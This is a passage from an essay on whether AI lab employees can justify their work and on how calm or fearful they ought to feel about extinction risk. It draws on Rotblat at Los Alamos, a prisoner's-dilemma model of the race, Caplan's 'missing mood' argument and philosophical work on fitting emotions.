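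Rotblat left only after James Chadwick, who had led the British team, told him that Germany had no bomb project. He dated this to October. *The New York Review of Books* attributes the news to an American intelligence mission that entered Strasbourg late in the year, but it agrees that he left because of the news and not because of Groves's remark. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

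Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He says the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. In his view, most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

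It is fine to find a new reason for doing a job when the old one no longer applies, and ending a war quickly is a serious aim. But a person who took a job reluctantly should ask whether the new reason would have been enough to make her take it. Rotblat, for example, would not have gone to Los Alamos out of curiosity.

People who justify their work by pointing to rivals therefore have to recheck that justification, and Rotblat's example shows how easily they put this off. Even he stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt his reason for being there, because he couldn't be certain that it had lapsed. A lab employee today will have even more trouble, since her company's rivals are real and she may never get news as clear as Chadwick's. She would do better to decide in advance what would change her mind. She also has to check whether her own company is the safer one, because the justification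 depends on this. Anthropic's employees had a reason to re-examine that assumption when the company dropped its unilateral pledge in February 2026, and some evidence for it when the company delayed pretraining in November.

Carlsmith accepts that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and either campaign for restraint or do alignment research and give it away. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do so. But his essay doesn't say what would show that the time had come, and without such a sign an employee could keep waiting, as Rotblat did.

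Rechecking also protects the world less when the job is capabilities work. Rotblat had helped to show in Liverpool that a bomb was feasible, and he couldn't undo that by leaving. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* argues that a weapon design made for an emergency remains after the emergency ends, when its inventor no longer controls it. The same is true of a better pretraining method. A researcher who finds a better way to detect deception in models also leaves something behind, but she is much less likely to regret it.

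Security officials forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt them to re-examine their own reasons. Four decades later he said he couldn't guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation. He thought that people abandon their moral ideas once a war starts, and that the important thing was to prevent such situations.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

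Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, whose German rivals had dropped out of the race, AI companies face competitors who can also justify their work by saying that someone worse would do it. If every lab claims that its rivals are less responsible, at least one lab is wrong, and its staff may be as sincere as anyone else's.

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to race or hold back. The invented scores below show how good each lab thinks the result would be for the world.

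| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

If B holds back, A prefers to race, because it trusts itself to build the technology well and would score 4 instead of 3. If B races, A still prefers to race, because holding back would leave the future to B and score 0 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 1, when both could have scored 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the better choice for itself whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This can happen even if neither lab is greedy, as long as each trusts itself more than it trusts the other.

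Carlsmith compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, but his own beliefs suggest that labs could cooperate more easily than that. He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else will do it anyway. A lab that agreed with him would not want to race if its rival was holding back. Its score for racing alone might be 2 instead of 4, so it would hold back as long as it was sure the other lab would too. Two such labs would need only a reliable way to check on each other. In a true prisoner's dilemma, someone would also have to punish cheating, because each lab would still gain by breaking the agreement.

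### Acting on the policy you want everyone to follow

According to one argument, a responsible lab should stop racing even without an agreement. The labs' leaders have similar evidence and reason in similar ways, so each leader's decision is evidence of what the others will decide. Each leader should therefore choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Since it is better for all of them to hold back than to race, each should hold back.

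The scores in the table show how similar the labs have to be. Let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. A's expected score is 3*q* if it holds back and *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, if it races. Holding back is better when *q* is above two-thirds. A sceptic will say that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A should take B's choice as given and race. Philosophers still disagree about whether such correlations should count when one choice doesn't affect the other.

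This argument is more careful than asking "What if everybody did it?" Smart rejected that question because it ignores the possibility that some people will do the thing and others won't. Glover objected that the answer depends on how one describes the act. For example, it sounds disastrous for every company to race, but less so if each races only until its rivals verifiably agree to stop.

Carlsmith replies to the policy argument along Smart's lines. Some companies in the race, and some that might enter it, profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their decisions aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the way the argument requires, so Anthropic can't influence them by holding back. He grants that under some theories Anthropic might have to follow the policy these companies would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural.

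Carlsmith is right that a single determined racer defeats the simple version of the argument. If B is certain to race, A scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. But with more than two labs, another comparison also matters. Suppose A and B reason alike while C will race regardless. A and B can then choose between a race among all three labs and one that C runs alone. If C is years behind, their restraint allows more time for safety research or for passing a law. If C is a few months behind and careless, their restraint mostly gives it the lead. So Carlsmith's reply justifies racing only if the determined racers are also close, which he does not try to show.

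How we know which labs are determined to race also matters. A company's claim that it will never slow down is weak evidence, because making the claim may discourage competitors. Carlsmith was writing in late 2025. The following August, OpenAI paused its frontier training, and in September the heads of rival labs called for a slower pace. They might still have refused a binding agreement, but evidently not all of them were indifferent to what others did. A lab that races because it thinks its rivals will never stop also looks to them like a determined racer.

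A lab can avoid giving that impression by racing only while others do and publicly committing to stop if they verifiably stop. It can want every other lab to adopt the same policy, and one reckless company is no reason to abandon it. If a government can force that company to comply, the company doesn't have to share the lab's reasoning. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to support and join that kind of restraint. So although his reply partly excuses a lab for not stopping alone, it doesn't excuse resisting a law that would stop everyone.

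Individual researchers are in a different position, because those who fear extinction are probably more alike than the companies are. They read the same essays and often know one another. Carlsmith acknowledges that such correlations might count against joining a lab even when one person's work would do good. He still thinks researchers such as Hubinger are right to be there, but he relies on intuition rather than a detailed argument.

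His intuition is easier to defend for safety work than for capabilities work. If every worried safety researcher refused to work at a frontier lab, the labs could keep building models with fewer people looking for the dangers, whereas if every worried capabilities researcher refused, the labs would lose some of the people who make their models stronger and could not replace them all with equally good ones. A worried engineer who takes a pretraining job because someone worse would do it may be mistaken about that, since the next candidate may be another worried engineer who reasons the same way.

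## What the missing mood argument infers from calm

People who say that lab staff discuss extinction too calmly are usually borrowing an argument about politics that the economist Bryan Caplan made in a January 2016 blog post, *The Missing Moods*. He compares the mood that reasonable people with a given view would have with the mood of the people who actually hold it. If the reasonable mood is missing, he trusts the actual holders less.

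One of Caplan's examples is war. Modern wars almost always kill large numbers of innocent people. Caplan is a pacifist, but he accepts that a war could be justified. He thinks a reasonable hawk would feel sorrow and keep looking for a peaceful way out. This hawk would do painstaking research, and allow for how often past predictions about foreign policy had been wrong, before concluding that killing thousands of civilians was the only way to avoid something worse. Caplan has never met a hawk like this. The hawks he knows are angry and macho, and when he mentions dead civilians, they talk about the enemy's collective guilt or even laugh. He grants that their mood doesn't make their view false, but he calls it a strong reason to think the view is false.

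Caplan argues the same way about immigration. Moving from a poor country to a rich one is an almost certain way out of poverty, because the same worker produces more in the rich one. Someone might still have good reasons to restrict immigration, but he thinks a reasonable restrictionist would feel anguish at wasting such an opportunity, and pity for people punished for having the wrong parents. He has come across a few restrictionists like this, but most seem to him angry and xenophobic. He admits his own side has the same problem. Many pacifists sympathise with the evil regimes they don't want to fight, and he has heard libertarians sneer at the poor.

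Caplan had introduced the idea a month earlier on the economics site Econlib, where he called it a "fallible heuristic" for people who lack the time or expertise to check a claim directly. He also wrote that people are right to find a calm speaker more reliable than a hysterical one, and to trust someone who discusses war crimes sombrely over someone who is flippant about them. So he doesn't object to calm, and his reasonable hawk could speak very quietly as long as he showed that the deaths mattered to him.

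### From hawks to AI researchers

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to AI in *Musk's non-missing mood* (2021). He and his colleagues had spoken to many machine learning researchers who claimed to see a 5%, 15% or even 40% chance that AI would destroy human civilisation within a few decades. Many didn't seem very upset, worried or sad about this, or seem to be doing anything in particular as a result.

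Muehlhauser contrasted them with Elon Musk. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Musk about AI, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and said he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down or regulate it, including President Obama, Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors, but nobody had listened. Muehlhauser also believed Musk's claim that he had founded Neuralink, a brain-implant company, mainly to avert an AI catastrophe. Muehlhauser doubted that implants would help but was glad Musk was trying.

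Musk is an awkward role model, because a person can feel the right dread about AI and still do harm. He helped found OpenAI. Forum readers who discussed Muehlhauser's post agreed that Musk took the danger seriously, but some thought OpenAI had made it worse.

Muehlhauser also changed Caplan's argument, which was about hawks who ignore the harm done by a policy they support. Muehlhauser's version is about researchers who seem unmoved by a danger they say they believe in. A lab employee's calm could mean that he is ignoring the harm his work might do, as the hawks do, which would cast doubt on his judgement that the work is worth the risk. It could also suggest, as with the researchers, that he doesn't think there is much risk at all.

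Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and effective altruism, complained about people who are worried by AI but call new reports of its capabilities "exciting". His example was METR's projection of the length of tasks that AI systems will be able to complete. He couldn't imagine what led people to call evidence of humanity's possible demise exciting, and he didn't trust that it would also lead them to reduce the danger. He later looked for the posts he remembered and couldn't find them, so the evidence for this habit is only his memory.

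A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that the complaint had some merit, but that people had been excited because METR had precisely measured a trend already under way. A seismologist can be excited about a better instrument without hoping for an earthquake. Dickens had other reasons for distrust, including the companies' broken promises, the money safety researchers stand to make from AI, and how much many of them enjoy machine learning. These reasons are stronger than a word on social media because they would apply equally to a researcher who looked miserable.

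### Disbelief, poor judgement and callousness

Critics draw at least three conclusions from a researcher's calm, none of which follows from the calm alone. They may decide that he doesn't really believe what he says, that his judgement is unreliable, or that he has a moral fault.

A critic who infers disbelief from calm has to assume that real believers are less likely to be calm than people who only claim to believe. This psychological assumption is complicated by the fact that people can believe something without feeling it. Carlsmith described his own case in 2023. When someone first mentioned the danger of AI to him, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later accepted the argument but still couldn't picture the catastrophe. When he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing them, the colleague answered "whirling knives". He met many others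 who were intellectually convinced but still had a gut expectation that life would go on as normal.

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* describes a different split. Its author thinks doom is unlikely but recognizes that he might be wrong, so he will accept a probability of, say, 25% for the sake of discussion. His feelings follow his own lower estimate. He isn't lying, but the figure he uses in debate doesn't show what he expects to happen.

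Some of the researchers in Muehlhauser's account may have been doing the same, since he says they gave their estimates "perhaps after some discussion and argument". Someone who concedes a 15% risk to a persistent visitor may soon forget it, and then calm is fairly good evidence that the belief is shallow. It is much weaker evidence in Hubinger's case, because he volunteered his estimate and has made the problem his career.

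A critic who concludes that a researcher's judgement is unreliable has to assume that the careful attention behind good judgement would also have produced the missing mood. This is plausible when a hawk laughs at civilian deaths, because anyone who had thought hard about them would find it difficult to laugh. It is less plausible when someone is merely composed. Few patients would want an oncologist who wept over every scan, though they would worry about a flippant one.

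A critic who concludes that a calm lab employee has a moral fault has to assume that the employee ought to feel something, such as fear or grief, that he is able to feel it, and that his failure to feel it shows he cares too little about the people in danger. Observing his behaviour can't settle whether fear or grief is the right response to the danger, because that is a question about value.

The charge of callousness also conflicts with the charge of disbelief, because nobody can be callous about a danger he doesn't think exists. If Hubinger privately put the risk at nearly zero, he would be misleading the public, but he would not be indifferent to the deaths of eight billion people. His disbelief would even be mildly reassuring, since someone with inside knowledge would be less worried than he claimed. A critic may suspect both faults, but has to decide which one the calm is evidence of.

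### How much calm should change an observer's mind

The charge of disbelief can be put in terms of Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer hears a researcher say that AI might kill everyone, and thinks there is a 70% chance that he sincerely believes it. Half of sincere people would look calm while saying it, and so would 90% of insincere people. The researcher looks calm. The probability that he is sincere is now

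(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.35 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 56%.

Among 1,000 such researchers, 700 would be sincere. Of these, 350 would look calm, as would 270 of the 300 insincere ones, so 350 of the 620 calm researchers would be sincere. Seeing calm should make the observer more suspicious, but she should still think the researcher is more likely to be sincere than not.

If people adapt to dread, so that 80% of sincere people look calm, the same calculation gives 0.56 ÷ 0.83, or about 67%, and the observer has learned almost nothing. If sincere people looked calm as often as insincere ones, she would learn nothing from their calm.

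| Sincere people who look calm | Chance that a calm person is sincere | Chance that a visibly upset person is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 92% |
| 80% | 67% | 82% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

The last column matters because an observer who becomes more suspicious when a researcher is calm must become less suspicious when he is upset. She can't treat his calm as proof that he doesn't believe in the danger and also dismiss his distress as an act.

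How much we can infer from a researcher's calm also depends on the size and timing of the risk they estimated. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that there was no missing mood to explain, because a person's chance of getting cancer in the next few decades is about as high as these estimates of extinction, or higher, and cancer is a worse way to die. The comparison leaves out everyone else who would die, but it is a reasonable guide to how much people fear for themselves. Many people live cheerfully with a 5% risk of something terrible several decades away, but far fewer would at 40%, or if the danger were due within ten years, as in Hubinger's estimate. Muehlhauser's examples run from 5% to 40%, and calm should be much weaker evidence at the bottom of that range than at the top.

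Nobody has measured how often sincere believers in an AI catastrophe look calm. Caplan ended his 2015 post by asking what psychologists knew about the link between mood and accuracy. One Econlib reader mentioned research finding that depressed people correctly recognise when they have no control over a situation, but also tend to think they have none when they do. That suggests a gloomy person may be right about a bad situation only because he is always gloomy.

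### Disputed values and suspected insincerity

Caplan's examples persuade people who already share his values. A restrictionist or a hawk who cares much more about his fellow citizens than about foreigners has less reason for anguish or regret. He may be wrong to care so little about foreigners, but Caplan would have to argue that, and pointing to the person's mood doesn't show it. When Caplan republished the argument's premises as a test of other people's credibility, a reader on Econlib replied that by the same reasoning, a reasonable anti-communist should sound sad about giving up on perfect equality. The reader called the test a dishonest debating tactic that anyone could use against anyone.

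Another reader there, Adam Casey, pointed out that people don't usually support policies they think have terrible drawbacks. He told Caplan that a supporter of open borders ought to be very nervous about the collapse of Western civilisation. Caplan isn't nervous, presumably because he doesn't think it will happen.

This reply works for most of the people Caplan criticises, but Hubinger and Marks can't use it. Both have said that the work could end in extinction, so a critic can rely on their own view of the danger. In this respect, the missing mood argument is stronger against lab staff than against hawks.

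The critic may also assume too much about how a calm person weighs the danger against other things. The discussion of Dickens's post turned to Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Sevilla had written that he put the chance of AI turning out badly for humans at 15%, but on balance supported faster development, partly so that his family and friends would live to benefit. One commenter took this to mean that he thought the risk of extinction unimportant. Others answered that a person can care about two things and trade one against the other, and that Sevilla had said he worried about some AI dangers and not others. His lack of gloom doesn't show that he made the number up, though his priorities are open to serious criticism, since many of the people he would expose to a 15% risk would not choose it.

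A critic who already thinks lab jobs are indefensible is especially likely to move from disagreeing with the employees to accusing them of insincerity. She finds their conclusion so obviously wrong that she looks for a hidden reason behind it, and she thinks she sees one in their calm. She can guard against this by looking at people who hold the same beliefs but whose choices she approves of. Benton, for example, shares his former colleagues' view of the danger and now works at METR. If he and others who left are just as calm as those who stayed, calm can't explain why some people are willing to work at a lab.

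A forum reader who discussed Caplan's post suggested reversing its order, and checking for a missing mood only after becoming suspicious of someone's argument. For instance, a lab employee may say she will stay only as long as her company is safer than its rivals, but be unable to say what would change her mind. That is a gap in her reasoning whatever she feels. If it doesn't bother her at all, that is a further sign that she hasn't thought much about leaving.

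### Temperament and getting used to it

Observers also see only what people choose to show. A commenter called Robert wrote on Muehlhauser's post that he had young children and thought AI would very probably kill them. He used to harangue everyone he knew about it, but his wife got angry at what she saw as a depressing attitude, and he stopped for the sake of his relationships. His acquaintances would now see a calm man. Public figures have more reasons to control what they show. A commenter on Econlib suggested that hawks hide their sympathy for civilians so that the enemy won't try to exploit it, and another concluded that public moods are often more noise than signal. Hubinger's readers had even less evidence, because they were judging his mood from a few lines of text.

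An observer who knew exactly what someone felt would still need to know what that person would feel if he were sincere. A reader of Caplan's first post doubted that anyone can know this. He guessed that 100 people picked at random would not agree on which mixture of emotions a belief ought to produce, and that if they did, they would only be repeating the attitudes of their time.

Robert theorized that everyone has a normal level of anxiety and returns to it within weeks or months of any bad news, even a death sentence. He offered no data for this, but lab staff have had much longer than a few months to adjust. In 2015, a reader of Caplan's argument about fossil fuels similarly said that people had known about the danger for decades, so a reasonable person would have got over the initial sadness long before. Another reader observed that Caplan rarely sounds anguished when he writes about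 open borders, even though their absence keeps billions of people poor. If Caplan can care about a cause for years without sounding upset, a safety researcher can too.

The DeepMind researcher who answered Dickens thought that, because AI advances constantly, anyone who felt the full weight of every advance would soon burn out and leave. He thought most of those who remain in the field therefore do not react this way. If he is right, most people at the labs would be calm even if all of them were sincere. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a personal account by someone whose gut feelings came to match their beliefs about death and AI, warns that this change has drawbacks.

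But getting used to a danger can be a fault. The Indian Express opinion piece *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* compares the public to a smoker who knows smoking is harmful and keeps smoking. The smoker believes that cigarettes kill, so his calm doesn't show disbelief, but it may show that he has stopped letting the belief affect what he does. In a lab employee, that would be worse than merely failing to look worried.

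Carlsmith takes a similar view of his own gut feelings. He used to think his lack of alarm was an important sign that the arguments might be wrong, but he later gave it less weight. Young men going to war may sincerely say they expect the trenches to be horrible and still be shocked when they arrive. Most people don't feel in their gut that they will die, and this is hardly evidence that they won't. He still thinks that someone who doesn't feel or act as though a stated belief were true "should stop and wonder". Questioning one's own calm is a better use of the argument than Caplan's, because a person can investigate why she is calm. She may find that she has adapted to a danger she takes seriously, or that she never believed the number she has been quoting.

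Adaptation also explains only half of Muehlhauser's complaint, which was that the researchers weren't upset *and* weren't doing anything about the danger. One forum reader guessed that people are upset when the argument first convinces them, but find nothing useful to do and build up defences. Another replied that AI researchers are unusually well placed to do something, since they can stop their research, switch to safety or tell people about the problem. An engineer in pretraining therefore has better options than just getting on with life, though a retired teacher who puts the risk at 15% may not.

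### When the people raising the alarm keep working

Many lab staff no longer fit Muehlhauser's 2021 description of the typical worried researcher as someone who did nothing about the worry. By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed July's open letter on pacing AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the times called for "extreme caution".

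Alarm at Anthropic dates back to at least July 2023, when the journalist Kevin Roose, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), wrote that dread had been a dominant theme of his conversations there. He felt like a restaurant critic visiting a kitchen where the staff wanted to talk about "nothing but food poisoning". The mood that critics said was missing was therefore visible in at least one lab three years before the public noticed it.

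When the public did notice, many people still didn't believe it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that they widely took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's flotation. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes others objecting that real believers would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. He replies that many AI researchers do seriously believe in the danger, and that people in the field have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. The objection also works only if a sincere believer would consider violence both effective and permissible, and someone can be terrified of AI yet think that bombing a data centre would be murderous and futile.

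The warnings aren't good marketing either. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt the companies' growth just as they were preparing to sell shares. The article adds that speaking out can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Those rewards give people who resign a possible selfish motive, but that motive hardly applies to Hubinger, who kept his job.

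The charge of disbelief is now weak against the staff who have spoken up, though it may still be fair against some who haven't. Their alarm is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry has imposed, and people can sincerely believe a story that their own colleagues spread. A large audience isn't good evidence that they are right either. Lichtenberg notes that the researcher Jan Leike wrote a nearly identical post when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, but it drew only 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's. One explanation he offers is an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. As alarm becomes more common, voicing it also takes less courage, so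 we learn less about a person from each new statement.

The argument that survives is closer to Caplan's original argument than to Muehlhauser's. Hubinger and Marks support, or at least take part in, a project that they say could kill everyone. As with Caplan's hawks, the question is whether they have looked hard enough at the possible harm and the alternatives. Marks's remark that many staff long to slow down, and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan, come close to what Caplan wanted from his hawks. These statements don't prove that either man has made the right choice, but they make it hard to argue that the two haven't noticed the danger.

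Some critics have therefore stopped arguing about mood. Newport is appalled because he believes the Anthropic researchers. In his view, they are publicly claiming to build something they consider a weapon of mass destruction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* why companies that are so worried don't just stop. He would have no reason to withdraw the question even if every lab employee were visibly distressed.

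## Which emotions fit the danger and the job

A critic who accepts that Hubinger believes what he says can still think he ought to be horrified. She might mean that horror is the correct response to a 10% chance of everyone dying, as fear is the correct response to a charging bear. Or she might mean that horror would have good effects, because he would work harder or resign. She needs a separate argument for each claim, because whether a feeling is correct doesn't determine whether it has good effects.

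### Correct feelings and useful feelings

An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly, so fear fits what is dangerous and shame fits what is shameful. In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing fit with moral propriety. According to Yao, they thought it may be a "moralistic fallacy" to conclude, just because a feeling is immoral, that it misrepresents its object. Yao goes on to criticise how they use the distinction. A review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke. The joke may be funny, in which case amusement fits it, but there may still be moral reasons not to be amused.

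Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, describes a recently widowed parent who may have a moral reason not to feel all the grief that would be fitting, because that much grief could harm the children. Mason also imagines a demon who will torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable. Admiring it would be very prudent but not fitting.

People make both mistakes about lab staff. Some say that dread is an overreaction because it makes people miserable and unproductive, but those effects have no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Others say that safety researchers should feel guilty because guilt would keep them honest. That is the demon's kind of reason, and it doesn't show that the researchers have done anything to feel guilty about.

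Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, discusses feelings that fit a situation but make it worse. She begins with a 1965 debate in Cambridge between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley agreed that white Americans had treated black Americans terribly, but warned that black anger would meet with white violence. Srinivasan is willing to suppose that anger usually makes things worse, but she argues that it can still be apt if it is a proportionate response to a real moral violation that the angry person knows about. She compares apt anger to appreciating beauty, which is worth more than merely knowing that something is beautiful. She thinks something would be missing in a person who did everything morality required but was unmoved by injustice. Giving up apt anger for better results may be right, but it is a sacrifice.

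A sceptic would say that only people's actions matter, not whether their emotions fit the situation. Srinivasan answers that the same doubt could be raised about anything people value for its own sake, including truth. But giving up a fitting emotion for a better outcome is easier to justify when extinction is at stake than in the cases she discusses. If calm makes a researcher even slightly more likely to prevent extinction, it would be strange to cultivate dread merely because it is accurate.

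Srinivasan also thinks there is something insensitive about telling victims of injustice not to get angry, partly because the adviser is often complicit in the arrangements that make their anger backfire. Similarly, an Anthropic employee who tells a frightened member of the public that panic doesn't help may be right, but his company contributes to the danger.

### What a one-in-ten chance calls for

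Fear can be fitting even when the feared harm will probably never happen. In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter assumes that fear fits dangerousness, meaning a probability of harm to something of value. Passengers who learned in mid-air that their plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing would have good reason to be afraid, even though they would probably land safely.

Worry is fitting under narrower conditions. In *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment*, Fritz (2022) argues that it is fitting to worry about an outcome only if the evidence makes it rational to suspend judgment on whether it will happen. Hubinger's estimate leaves the outcome open, so worry fits. It would not fit if the evidence overwhelmingly showed that humanity was doomed or that it was safe.

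If the risk is around 10%, as Hubinger estimates, fear fits much better than grief. Grief fits a loss, and at those odds humanity will probably survive, so someone who mourns humanity now treats a possibility as a fact. A parent might still grieve for something she has already lost, such as her confidence that her children will grow old.

Feeling nothing can also be unfitting. In Fritz (2023), *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, a man hears on the news that a hurricane is about to destroy his home town and probably kill many of his friends and family. If he felt only a twinge of fear, his reaction would be far too weak, and it would be absurd to say that he could correct it by feeling no fear. Fritz compares that view to a rule under which people deserve more criticism as their confidence in a well-supported claim falls from 80% towards zero, but none once it reaches zero.

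Fritz thinks that people constantly lack feelings that would be fitting, which should make critics of lab staff more forgiving. Within a few seconds, a driver may hear about an unjust policy on the radio, pass a dead animal and notice the lovely weather, and few drivers would respond emotionally to all three. A fully fitting emotional life is at best a remote ideal, and people often fall short of it without being to blame. Someone may feel too little because she is tired, not because she thinks the thing doesn't matter. So an engineer who feels nothing when she reads Hubinger's figure has responded unfittingly, but almost everyone responds unfittingly to something several times a day.

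Fit doesn't prescribe an exact amount of fear either. Fritz argues in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* that nobody goes wrong by taking no pleasure in a rather beautiful cupboard door or failing to worry about slightly worrying news from the stock market. A wildfire near one's home does call for fear, though a range of intensities may fit. A 10% chance of extinction is more like the wildfire, so some fear is called for, but two researchers could feel different amounts without either being mistaken.

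The fear also needn't be continuous. Mason notes that "Beth feels guilty about hurting Sue" can mean that Beth feels guilt now, or that she tends to feel it when she thinks of Sue. A researcher who fears extinction in the second sense can still enjoy ordinary activities.

### Whether fear should grow with the number of lives

Mason holds that an emotion's strength should be proportional to its object. If so, the death of everyone seems to warrant billions of times more fear than the death of one person, which is more than anyone can feel.

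Part of this puzzle comes from using one word for two fears. Hubinger's fear for others should grow with the number of people in danger, but his fear for himself should not, because his own chance of dying is the same whether AI kills him alone or kills everyone.

People's concern for others hardly grows with the number who need help, and sometimes shrinks. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this numbing. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to a charity that feeds hungry people in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

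When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the work in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no sign that a single identified victim attracted more help. Their participants only imagined donating, which may explain the different result. But the replication still suggests that people are insensitive to numbers, because participants said they would give no more to a crisis affecting millions than to one child.

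*Psychic Numbing*, a page from the Arithmetic of Compassion project that Slovic helped set up, describes a more extreme result from his group. In that study, compassion began to fade when the number of people in danger rose from one to two.

Other researchers have found similar effects. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes a survey about migrating birds that drown in ponds of oil. People who heard that 2,000 birds were affected each year were willing to pay $80 for nets to cover the ponds. Those who heard 20,000 were willing to pay $78, and those who heard 200,000 were willing to pay $88. Each person heard only one figure, so nobody could see that the amount rose by $8 when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

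Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret. The Kellogg School of Management (2010) reports a study of 133 American court cases in which someone had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Total damages fell as the number of victims rose. Cases with many victims may have differed in other ways, such as how badly each person was hurt, but the researchers found the same pattern in two experiments.

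These studies show how people respond to numbers, but whether they should respond in proportion is a question about value. A less demanding rule is that fear should rise one step each time the number of deaths is multiplied by ten. Going from one death to 8 billion would then take about ten steps, and we could subtract one because the chance of extinction is 10%. A person might just be able to feel that many levels of fear. But the rule would put the death of one child on the lowest step, and a parent's fear of that death shouldn't be so weak.

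Nobody can feel eight billion times as much fear for humanity as for one person, so it makes more sense to let the number count in other ways. Mason thinks attention and motivation are parts of an emotion and help determine whether it is proportionate. For instance, fear that correctly represents a mild danger is still excessive if it takes over a person's attention. If that is right, fear for humanity could differ from fear for one person in how much someone will give up because of it, even if her heart beats no faster. Slovic, writing about genocide, similarly concluded that people can't depend on their feelings about mass death and must commit themselves to laws and institutions based on reasoned argument.

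### The case for keeping calm

Soares, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone if companies build it soon, has long advised people not to let their mood track the state of the world. He thinks many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to turn it up whenever they hear bad news. He calls this thinking in stories, because they imagine themselves as a film detective who grows grimmer as the danger to a kidnapped child increases and relaxes only when the child is safe. He argues that a person's grimness has perhaps a dozen settings at most, too few to represent the troubles of billions of people. If it could represent them, it would stay at maximum for the rest of the person's life.

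He proposes using it locally, so that people become grimmer when the work in front of them gets harder and more cheerful when they can rest. He thinks they can look at the worst things in the world, feel a cold resolve to change them, and then enjoy an afternoon picnic. He also recommends dark humour.

This advice is about which mood is useful, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that fear fits the danger. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz argues that the conflict between fitting anxiety and self-interest is almost inescapable, because so many possible outcomes are bad that anyone who felt all the anxiety that fitted her situation would have a terrible life.

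The worry about burnout supports Soares, though the evidence for it is mostly testimony. The DeepMind researcher thought that people who felt every advance would soon leave. A reader of Muehlhauser's post said that, in his experience, people constantly weighed down by the state of the world become depressed, burn out more often and don't do creative research. He thought it reasonable for people who work on AI risk to freak out occasionally, and had done so himself, but he didn't want every alignment researcher to feel obliged to show it. Neither man counted how many frightened people had carried on working well. Still, if a safety researcher's work is useful, anything that makes her quit harms other people too.

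### When calm hides the stakes

Soares's advice suits a person who has already decided what to do, while someone still choosing a job may need to feel more. Her calm could come from having weighed the danger, but the bird survey suggests it could also come from the way people react to any large number. If she works out that a job would cause 2,400 expected deaths, she may feel no worse than if the answer were 24, in which case her mood won't help her notice a misplaced decimal point.

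Soares could accept this, because he thinks people should become grimmer when the task in front of them is hard, and deciding whether to join a frontier lab is a hard task. His picnic would come after the decision.

But fear may not make her decide better. Fear, too, responds poorly to numbers, and it can push people towards racing as easily as towards caution. Rotblat began work on the atomic bomb because he was afraid of a German one. The staff of a lab may be more afraid of what a careless rival would build than of their own models, so a call for more fear would need to specify which danger they should fear.

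Writing about climate change, Ballet, Bazin and Petit (2022) draw on the philosopher John Dewey to argue that moderate fear makes action possible but intense fear destroys the ability to act. They therefore reject campaigns that predict the collapse of civilisation. Their argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and a researcher can't use it to tell when her fear has stopped being moderate.

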